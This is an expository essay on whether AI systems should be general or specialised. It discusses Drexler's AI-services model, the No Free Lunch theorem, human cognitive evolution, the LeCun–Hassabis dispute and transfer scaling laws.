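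The comparison suggests that some tasks will belong together and others won't, so it doesn't always favour specialists. It is also imperfect. People specialise partly because they can learn only a few trades in a lifetime and each person has to be taught separately, whereas a developer can train one network in many trades and copy it at very little cost. On the other hand, services that belong to the same company don't need contracts with each other, so one reason firms keep work in-house doesn't apply to them.

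The size of a firm is also separate from the breadth of its AI systems. Drexler says his model is compatible with both centralised and decentralised development, so one company could own thousands of narrow services. A general model could also be copied and used by thousands of different companies.

### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report doesn't discuss foundation models, and it came out a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. In 2023, Matthew Barnett criticised the report for giving the impression that developers would train a new model for each task, using as little computing power as the task required. He argued that this had become very wasteful, because developers could train one large model and adapt it cheaply to almost anything. Barnett still expected some specialisation, since a general model costs more to run than a smaller one. A developer could shrink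 a model that only had to translate, whereas a model that ran a company might need all its breadth. He thought Drexler's services model needed updating but might still be right at its core.

Drexler reviewed the report himself the same year. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but acknowledged that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He said this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought.

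But Drexler also saw support for his model in how easily developers could adapt language models to particular jobs. He thought general ability makes specialisation easier. He expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions, coordinate other models, and become functionally equivalent to general agents that serve human purposes.

This is a substantial revision, because a collection that contains such a service no longer consists only of narrow systems. Drexler's position is now close to that of Hassabis, who expects general systems to call on specialised tools. They may still differ over how much work the general system should do itself and how closely people should direct it.

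Drexler has continued to emphasise specialisation. In the subtitle of a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he writes that being a generalist is itself becoming a specialised role. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic overview, lists among his themes the idea that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. This is more modest than claiming that services could replace general systems altogether, and the small models might themselves be adapted from general ones.

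Several of Drexler's predictions have held up. Companies sell AI mainly as a service, and they usually train a model centrally before releasing it to many users. Some specialised scientific systems, such as AlphaFold, also fit his picture of separate systems for separate tasks. But he was largely wrong about language and programming, where one model now covers tasks that he expected separate systems to do. Developers can often handle a task that no existing service covers just by writing new instructions for an existing model. Drexler also underestimated the appeal of general agents, which people now use for long software tasks.

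### One system or millions

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A participant in the discussion objected that the running copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, were much closer to one system. They had the same training and memories and roughly the same values, and showed no sign of forming rival factions. Barnett replied that the copies weren't working together towards any long-term goal, and that each was providing a bounded service, as Drexler had described.

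Both descriptions of GPT-4 were reasonable, because one was about what the copies had in common and the other was about how they acted. Developers have since put AI agents to work in large teams, so copies can now act together if someone sets them up to. But even copies that never communicate aren't evidence that narrow systems can replace general ones, because each copy is itself general. Running more copies of a model gets more work done without adding new specialities.

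Counting copies can also overstate the number of independent opinions. Drexler wants different services to propose solutions and criticise each other's work. If each critic misses 10% of the faults in a design, two critics whose mistakes are independent would both miss only 1%, but two that make the same mistakes would still miss 10%. Developers can make copies less alike by fine-tuning them or giving them different instructions, so two copies would probably both miss between 1% and 10%.

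## The case that specialists will outperform generalists

Drexler argued that a collection of services could cover everything a general system does. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and expect specialists to do each task better. They want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. A single system might do both, but they think it very unlikely to match the best specialist at either job unless it contains the equivalent of two specialists.

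They would therefore replace general intelligence as the field's goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks humans can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns.

### Limited resources and competition

Every system has limited energy, computing power and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that concentrates these on a few tasks should beat one that spreads them over many. If the number of tasks grows without limit, each task's share falls to zero.

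This argument depends on how much real tasks have in common. It is right if they share nothing. But suppose that each of ten tasks takes 80 units of learning that all ten share, plus 20 units of its own. Ten separate specialists would need 1,000 units. With the same 1,000 units, one general system could do the shared learning once and have 92 units left for what is particular to each task. A specialist given all 1,000 units could still devote more to its one task, but few tasks are worth that much. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when they share structure, though they also cite negative transfer, in which training on one task harms performance on another.

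Living things face similar trade-offs. Traits that suit an animal to one habitat often handicap it in others, so a species that lives in several habitats is never ideally suited to any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same pressure in markets, where firms that perform too badly disappear. They expect customers to abandon AI systems that are too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate for the job.

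These comparisons are weaker than the point about resources. An animal can't change its body when it moves, whereas a general AI system can take new instructions or call a specialised program. Competition also favours whatever sells, and many companies now build their products on general models. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) favour specialised AI in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, but warn against taking specialisation too far. They borrow the biological term hypertelia, for organs that have outgrown their purpose, such as antlers too heavy for a deer. Similarly, a tool that fits one set of circumstances too closely may fail in any other.

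Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that much of "doing anything" is planning, which is very hard for computers in the worst case. In a standard version, a planning problem consists of facts that can be true or false, actions that change them, and a goal. Fifty facts allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. A specialist can avoid the worst cases if its field has a helpful pattern. For example, a program that schedules lifts can rely on every floor being reachable from every other. However, a general system that recognises the pattern can use it too, and it doesn't have to solve every conceivable planning problem to be useful.

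### The No Free Lunch theorem

The mathematical part of the case is the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet also used against general intelligence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. The person knows whether each bowl is hot or cold, whether it is bright or dull, and whether it smells.

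There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the person has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four rules still fit, because each of the two untried kinds could be tasty or not. The table shows how many mistakes three guesses would contain under each of these rules.

| Truth about the two untried kinds | Guess: neither is tasty | Guess: only the second is tasty | Guess: both are tasty |
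|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every guess is wrong half the time on average, no better than a coin toss. This holds whichever six kinds the person tries and however they taste.

More exactly, if each input in a finite set has one of k possible labels and every labelling of the set is equally likely, then any method that learns from labelled examples has an expected accuracy of exactly 1/k on inputs outside its examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are n inputs and the learner has seen the labels of m of them, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit what it has seen. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those give a new input any particular label, so any prediction has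 a 1/k chance of being right. In the oatmeal example, this is 2 out of 4 labellings.

Averaged over all 256 rules, a method designed for oatmeal does no better than a general one, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer specialists. A specialist has an advantage only if its designers know something about the problems it will be given, and the theorem assumes they know nothing.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem partly to reject definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task, and it works well for this. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that a learner can be general only in relation to some set of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to support their claim that specialists will win at real tasks, but that claim doesn't follow from it. According to The Decoder's news report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis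 accepts that the theorem constrains any finite system but says that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence.

### The structure of real problems

If all labellings are equally likely, no number of examples can reveal anything about the next case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that averaging equally over all labellings therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

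A related theorem covers search, such as looking for the best aircraft wing by testing one design after another. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods do equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems only if the set contains every reshuffling of each problem. A reshuffling reassigns the same performance scores among the designs at random, so moving a rivet could turn the best wing into the worst. In real engineering, similar wings usually perform similarly. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to include every reshuffling, so some search methods can do better on them than others.

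In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured how much pattern real data contain. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Most strings have no such pattern, and at most 1 in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. But Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, and found that the labels in most datasets needed far less space than random labels would.

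Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, even outside the field they were built for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and used them to train a network designed for photographs. The network predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Even untrained language models, whose connections are random, produced simple sequences much more often than complex ones. The researchers conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems should play no part in debates about which assumptions to build into a model.

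David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, had already objected to this kind of reply. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he says that showing some problems are more likely than others doesn't show which method suits them. A method's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of its performance on each problem multiplied by the probability of meeting that problem. A preference for simple patterns therefore helps only if most of the problems we meet are simple, which is an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert hasn't justified giving all problems equal weight either. They still accept the weaker conclusion that every method that learns only from data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

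So a learner has to assume something, but the assumption can be very broad. In an example adapted from Ebtekar and colleagues, a learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. The rule "x goes to x" fits, but so does

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

which sends 0 to −352. A preference for short programs picks the first rule, and the same preference can be applied to language, images or chemistry.

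Solomonoff induction is an idealised learner that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it matches every method a computer could run to within a constant, but that constant can be large when the other method is a specialist with background knowledge. They prove that if the ideal learner is given all the information already available, another method can beat it only to the extent that that method's code contains further information about the data.

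This explains a specialist's advantage better than the No Free Lunch theorem does. A protein specialist may win because it contains knowledge about proteins that a general system lacks, and giving the general system that knowledge should narrow the gap. But no real computer can run the ideal learner, and when computing power is limited, a specialist may still win by leaving out whatever its task doesn't need. The mathematical argument therefore reduces to a practical one about knowledge and computing power, and only experiments can show how much it matters in a particular field.

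### The bitter lesson

One possible argument against specialisation comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that, over 70 years, general methods that could use more computing power had beaten methods built on human expertise. In chess, the deep search that defeated Kasparov outperformed programs built on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off while computing keeps getting cheaper.

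Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton, but they distinguish between building expertise into a system and training it for one field. They expect that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but that the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins. AlphaZero fits both views, because its algorithm is general but each trained player plays only one game. Most of Sutton's examples are also general methods that produced narrow systems, so they don't show that one system should do everything.

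However, training only on proteins is also a human choice. If data from other fields would help, that restriction could hold a system back, as other built-in expertise can. Specialisation is therefore compatible with the bitter lesson only if a narrow focus keeps helping as training grows.

Built-in assumptions haven't disappeared, but in computer vision they have continued to weaken. Sutton praised networks that assumed little more than that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that networks with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced them.

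The trend is less clear for other kinds of data. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers to see whether language models could replace models designed for data such as tables, molecules and time series. One team removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems and found that the resulting systems were far smaller but predicted at least as well. Separate groups working on proteins, tables and chemistry found that representing their data as text wasn't enough, and added components that handle the structure directly. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated".

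That supports the view of Goldfeder and colleagues that broad systems do best when they have specialised parts, but a system with specialised parts can still be general. Rezaee also describes a partial exception, TabPFN, a model for tables that gets its assumptions mainly from pre-training on many invented tasks instead of from a specialised design. With some preparation of the data, it can compete with well-tuned networks designed for graphs (data about connections between things).

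### Security, modules and trade

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialisation mainly on engineering and economic grounds. They call a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few tasks, however complex it is inside. A general language model that users can reach only through a translation service would qualify, so they are partly arguing for adapted general models.

They concede that statistics seems to favour learning many things together. Stein's paradox concerns someone who estimates three or more unrelated quantities from noisy measurements. Suppose the measurements are 2, 3 and 1, each with an error variance of 1. The obvious estimates are the measurements themselves. But the person can expect a lower total squared error by multiplying all three by

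1 − 1/(2² + 3² + 1²) = 13/14

This gives about 1.86, 2.79 and 0.93. On average, the method reduces the total error whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are as unrelated as a rainfall, a price and a weight. But the estimate of any one quantity may get worse, so someone who cares only about the rainfall might still prefer a specialist.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the paradox leaves out the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Developers of general models collect huge amounts of text from the web, and its variety makes malicious material harder to spot. Models that accept long inputs also give attackers more room for instructions that bypass their safeguards.

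Specialised modules are easier to secure because engineers can test each one separately and give it only the access it needs. A module that sorts documents doesn't need a webcam or an internet connection, so an attacker who takes it over can do less harm. This works best when engineers can specify exactly what a module should do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that such specifications are extremely hard to write for translation, drafting emails and recommending content. The first two are common uses of general models.

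Proponents of specialised systems also argue from the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage that specialists could be useful even if a general system were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a general system can translate 100 pages or check 100 medical scans, while a specialist can translate 50 pages or check 10 scans. For each page translated, the general system gives up one scan, but the specialist gives up only a fifth of a scan. If people need both jobs done, the specialist should translate so that the general system has more time for scans. This holds only if the general system's time is scarce. If its owner can run another copy for less than the specialist costs, the specialist has no role.

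### Whether fast adaptation is a kind of generality

The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose looks much like general intelligence, because a system that could quickly learn any useful task would be general in the ordinary sense. They acknowledge that their goal is closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills.

They answer that "general" is the wrong word. Their definition excludes the endless tasks that nobody would find useful, and they think human abilities also cover only a small fraction of what is possible. They argue that the distinction is more than semantic because a field's stated goal affects what its researchers try to build. People who regard humans as general may aim only to imitate them, and so neglect useful tasks that no human can do.

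This objection is reasonable for some definitions, but Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal is still just as broad. Few people who call a system general mean that it can do every computable task. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates adaptivity from generality more clearly by defining adaptivity as a system's capacity to reconfigure itself for a problem without human help. A weather model could do this and still only forecast weather, whereas the system Goldfeder and colleagues want would have to adapt to anything humans can do.

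Measuring learning speed doesn't avoid the problem of choosing tasks, either. If a system learns card games in a minute and plumbing in a year, its overall score depends on which tasks the testers include and how they weight them. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

Their proposal is more distinctive as a design. They want a variety of models, including some that learn to predict how the world changes, with engineers deliberately joining specialised modules together. They doubt that language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time are enough, because small errors accumulate. LeCun has expressed this as a formula. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n tokens are right is

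(1 − e)ⁿ

If a language model makes an error on 1 in 1,000 tokens, its chance of making no errors is about 37% over 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% over 10,000. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Language models now often finish day-long software tasks, which they could hardly do if they never corrected their mistakes.

The design also resembles Drexler's development service. Each specialist would be narrow, but whatever trained them would be general if it could produce a specialist for any useful task.

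## What human intelligence shows about generality

People are the most familiar example of a learner that can take up almost any useful task, so all sides in this dispute argue from them. Yudkowsky sees people as evidence that one kind of mind can master a huge range of fields. Goldfeder and colleagues see humans as a specialised species that can't perceive its own limits. Drexler's services resemble an economy of human experts. The best comparison depends partly on what made humans so different from their nearest relatives.

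### People and chimpanzees

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the gap between the two species' achievements looks much larger. People fly across oceans, dive to the sea floor and build stations in orbit. Their ancestors did none of these things, so evolution can't have given people a separate instinct for each. In Yudkowsky's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a giant dam with a honeycomb inside. He concludes that the differences between human and chimpanzee brains add up to an ability to learn many fields, which he calls general intelligence.

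This argument leaves open which differences matter, and *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) describes the subject as still poorly understood. Humans may have a better learning algorithm, or procedure for turning experience into skill. If it worked on any subject, people would improve at everything at once. Yudkowsky expects a mixture of new algorithms, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain, all helping with subproblems that many tasks share.

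If a better algorithm explains the human advantage, a single discovery might improve AI in many fields. But developers could also use the discovery to train narrow systems, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero's algorithm.

### A larger primate brain

Human intelligence may have come from greater information capacity rather than a new algorithm. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans can process more information than other animals and share more of it among systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject what Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* calls "silver bullet" theories, which credit one feature such as social reasoning or tool use. In their view, the evidence for those theories doesn't separate special skills from general capacity. For instance, a chimpanzee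 might fail a test of social reasoning only because it has to remember too many things.

Counts of brain cells fit this explanation fairly well. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons. It stands out mainly for how many neurons it has. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the total at 86 billion, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives estimates of 8 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees and 5.6 billion for African elephants, whose brains are larger than ours.

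Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. The ratio is uncertain because three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, which would give ratios from 1.3 to 2.6.

A modest increase in capacity can produce an ability that looks entirely new. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognise only if it can remember at least four items. Increasing an animal's memory from three items to four therefore lets it recognise the pattern for the first time.

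Evolving a larger brain may also have required only small changes. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that slight differences in gene regulation, which prolonged growth before birth, contributed to the brain's size. One possible cause is extra rounds of division among the cells that later produce neurons. If each of these cells divides into two of the same kind, one extra round doubles their number.

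Researchers disagree about whether some brain regions grew more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex (most of the cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. However, Mariana Gabi and colleagues found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). Both findings could be right, because a region can take up more of the cortex without containing a larger share of its neurons.

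If brain size explains most of the human advantage, an AI system might become much more capable just by being made larger. But our ancestors already used their brains for many different tasks, so evolution was enlarging a fairly general system. Enlarging a narrow system wouldn't by itself make it general.

### Many evolved modules

Some evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists mostly of specialised parts, or modules. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay comparing theories of the brain, quotes a description of the mind as a "crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", such as those for recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. On this view, much of the mind's structure is innate, and learning happens mainly within particular modules.

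Damage to one region of the brain can leave someone unable to recognise faces but otherwise well. Such injuries seem to support this theory, but a general learner could show the same pattern. If a region has learned to recognise faces, damaging it will harm that skill whether or not the region evolved for the purpose.

Specialised mental modules alone can't easily explain how people design aircraft, because none of our ancestors needed to design them. People must be using old abilities for new purposes. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks it makes people bad at some of the new tasks. Programmers, for example, have to represent code with a visual system that evolved partly for avoiding predators.

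This explanation is the most favourable to Drexler, because it implies that specialised parts can together produce very general behaviour. But something still has to combine the parts for tasks that none of them evolved to do, which is the difficulty Ngo raised about AI services.

### What people learn from each other

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives much less credit to individual brains. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarises his view that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) quotes him as saying that we stand "on the shoulders of a very large pyramid of hobbits", meaning that progress comes from a great many ordinary people rather than a few giants.

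A toy model shows how powerful sharing could be. Suppose each generation of a group inherits a fraction p of the techniques its parents knew, and invents 10 more. The number of techniques eventually settles at

10 / (1 − p)

If the group passes on half of what it knows, it ends up with 20 techniques. Passing on 90% gives it 100, and passing on 99% gives it 1,000. Making the group that passes on half twice as inventive would raise its total only from 20 to 40. A large difference in achievement between two species could therefore come from a fairly small difference in how well their members copy one another.

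In this model, doubling inventiveness in the group that passes on 99% would add another 1,000 techniques, so culture multiplies the value of individual ability instead of replacing it.

Archaeology gives some support to the idea that capacity isn't enough. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analysed sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Europe. Producing them arguably took about as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago. If so, people had that capacity for over 30,000 years before writing developed. But the comparison is based on how much the signs could have encoded, and nobody knows how much they did encode.

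If culture explains most of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved, generality would help a lone mind much less than that difference suggests. A person who grew up without any inherited knowledge would have little chance of building an aircraft. A general AI system that had to discover everything for itself might be similarly limited, at least at first.

Foundation models, by contrast, start by learning from a huge amount of human writing, and their copies can share what they find. This gives them many of the benefits of culture, but it doesn't guarantee that they can go far beyond what people already know. New knowledge often requires experiments, and thinking faster can't speed up all of them.

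Culture doesn't clearly favour specialists either. To benefit from everything their society knows, people have to be able to learn farming, navigation, law and new fields as they appear. Each person then masters only a small part of that knowledge, and no engineer could build a modern airliner alone. But these specialists resemble adapted models more than narrow systems, because a surgeon can also cook, drive and read a contract, and could have trained as a pilot instead.

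### Differences between people

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean a common component in people's performance on different mental tests, now called the g factor. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and he attributed the overlap to such a component. In one set of students' results, French and English scores had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. French scores had a correlation of 0.88 with a central score that Spearman derived from all the tests.

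Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can predict. English therefore predicted about 45% of the variation in French, and the central score about 77%. In the simplest model, each test measures g plus something unrelated to the other tests. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with g:

correlation of French and English = (correlation of French and g) × (correlation of English and g)

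For French and English, this gives 0.67 = 0.88 × 0.76, so English would have a correlation of about 0.76 with g.

Yudkowsky counts g as some evidence for general intelligence, but he thinks differences among humans are mostly the wrong thing to study. He argues that someone trying to build the first aircraft should ask how birds fly at all, not why some pigeons fly better than others. Anything that all humans have equally can't cause differences in their scores. Language, for instance, might explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees but very little of the gap between two students who both speak fluently.

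The g factor also doesn't have to come from a single general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities that matter equally, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. A common factor would appear in the scores even though every ability was narrow. Common factors in AI benchmark scores don't have to come from a single general ability either.

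### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people only seem general to themselves. His main example was chess. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "We suck" at it because human brains lack the speed and memory to search enough possible moves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that a $30 gadget can beat people at the game. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

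Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He found it impressive that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is general in this sense, and Hassabis considers brains and foundation models to be approximate Turing machines.

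In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention. Even if a brain were approximately a Turing machine, it could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice the problems they can't handle because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

LeCun had explained this idea in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain could receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. A rule that answers yes or no to every pattern is one of

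2^(2^1,000,000)

possible rules. (With three inputs instead of a million, the same formula gives the 256 rules in the oatmeal example.) The visual cortex can compute hardly any of them.

LeCun also imagined a device that rearranges the fibres in a fixed, random order. The signal would contain the same information, but he is sure that even an infant would never learn to see as well with it. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from points close together in the world would arrive far apart. Nobody has tried this on a person. In the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, a network designed for photographs still made good predictions from images whose neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the handicap may be smaller than LeCun expects.

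The scrambled nerve is a better example of human specialisation than chess. Losing to a chess program shows that people have limited ability at one task, but it is little evidence of how many tasks they can do. A system can be fully general on the measure that sorts tasks by difficulty, even if its difficulty limit is low. Carlsen can also do many things that the program can't.

Counting how many of all possible rules a system can compute sets an impossible standard for generality. A device whose settings take N bits to describe can compute at most 2ᴺ different rules, so no brain or computer of realistic size could compute more than a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Most of the rules it missed would have no pattern or use.

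Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A cheap laptop can also run any program, given enough time and memory. People are unusual in how much they can learn in one lifetime, with an ordinary amount of data and a brain of fixed size.

LeCun and Hassabis agree about more than their exchange suggests. LeCun tells Manyika that he has no doubt machines will eventually match humans in every domain. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, both said that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun has also argued that real intelligence means being able to solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. This ability is close to what many people mean by general intelligence.

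Their disagreement still matters for what developers should build. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that people are specialised and very useful, so AI doesn't have to be general to be useful either. But people are specialised only in comparison with every possible task, and they are far more general than a chess engine or a weather model. Their usefulness is therefore at least as good a reason to build AI with roughly human breadth as it is to build narrow systems.

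### Minds that don't fit one scale

LeCun and Hassabis both take human intelligence as a reference point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that AI will fit on a single scale with humans. They reject the common view that AI will progress from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence, which would exceed people at almost everything.

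One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. This capacity is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are so many of both, any overall score depends on how the scorer groups and weights them.

Suppose one system scores 90 for mathematics and 30 for vision, while another scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the second system has the higher average, 65 to 60. If mathematics counts twice as much as vision, the first is ahead, 70 to 60. Neither choice of weights is obviously right. The weights wouldn't matter if one system were better at everything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others.

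Human intelligence tests are a poor guide to AI. An IQ test can help predict a person's other abilities because certain abilities tend to go together in humans, but language models can score above the human average without having all of those other abilities. One strange failure also doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make, but people fall for optical illusions that might not fool a different kind of mind.

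Chilson and Schwitzgebel would stop dividing AI into narrow and general, since every system is narrow in some ways and general in others. But they accept that chess machines have much more limited abilities than people on almost any plausible measure. Comparisons of breadth can therefore work when the difference is large. Deciding whether a foundation model is more general than a person is much harder, because each can do many things that the other can't.

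They also point out that people can function in very few environments, and that in the deep sea, for example, human plans would quickly fail. This is true of an unprepared swimmer, but people visit the deep sea in submersibles. Human generality therefore depends heavily on tools, which depend on many other people's knowledge.

### What carries over to AI

Humans show that one learner can acquire a great variety of skills, including many that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. They are therefore a counterexample to the claim that general systems, in this everyday sense, are impossible.

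The human example can't show how much of our advantage comes from breadth, because humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language and inherited knowledge, and these changed together in a single lineage. Breadth might also be separable from human-level ability. Yudkowsky points out that the human brain contains special support for running, throwing and outwitting other people, so a weaker mind without this support might still be very general.

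Human history also includes no group of truly narrow minds to compare with general ones. Companies divide work among specialists, but an accountant who finds an odd invoice can ask an engineer about it and understand most of the answer. A company whose workers could each do only one task, and couldn't talk about anything else, might perform far worse, or it might do well if someone designed the work carefully enough.

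AI developers can separate some of the factors that changed together in human evolution. They can train two networks of the same size, one on a single task and the other on many, and see which does that task better.

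## How training on many tasks affects performance on each

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, ran an early version of this test at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models trained only on Python. Others trained first on ordinary text, or on equal amounts of text and code in other programming languages, and then on Python. When there was little Python code to train on, the earlier training helped a lot, even though English prose and Python look very different.

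Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training on another. It is the main reason to think a general model could take over the work of narrow ones. If tasks have enough in common, the model has already learned part of each new task before it sees any examples of it.

### Transfer measured as data saved

Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer by how much Python the earlier training replaced. Suppose a model that trained on text and then on 1 million characters of Python predicts new Python as well as a model of the same size that trained on 50 million characters of Python and nothing else. The text was then worth 49 million characters. The team calls this the effective data transferred, and found that a simple formula fits it well when Python is scarce:

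effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (model size)^β

Fine-tuning data are in characters, and model size is the number of adjustable connections, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The constants depend on the earlier training:

| Earlier training | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

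For a model with 40 million connections that trains on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

That is about 475 times as much Python as the model was trained on. The formula is only approximate, since the team's plotted results for the same case show a ratio nearer 1,000. When the model has also been trained on other programming languages, the formula gives about 546 million characters, almost four times as much as with text alone.

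Transfer helps less when a model has more data on the task itself. If the same model had 3 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, training on text first would be equivalent to multiplying its Python data by only about 72. Larger models gain more from transfer, with a tenfold increase in size multiplying the amount of data transferred by about 2.4. Models trained only on a small amount of Python stopped improving as they got bigger, while those trained on text first kept improving.

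Text from the web contains some Python, but the team concluded that most of the benefit of training on this text came from the text itself rather than from early practice at Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. It multiplied the effective data by 4.5 instead.

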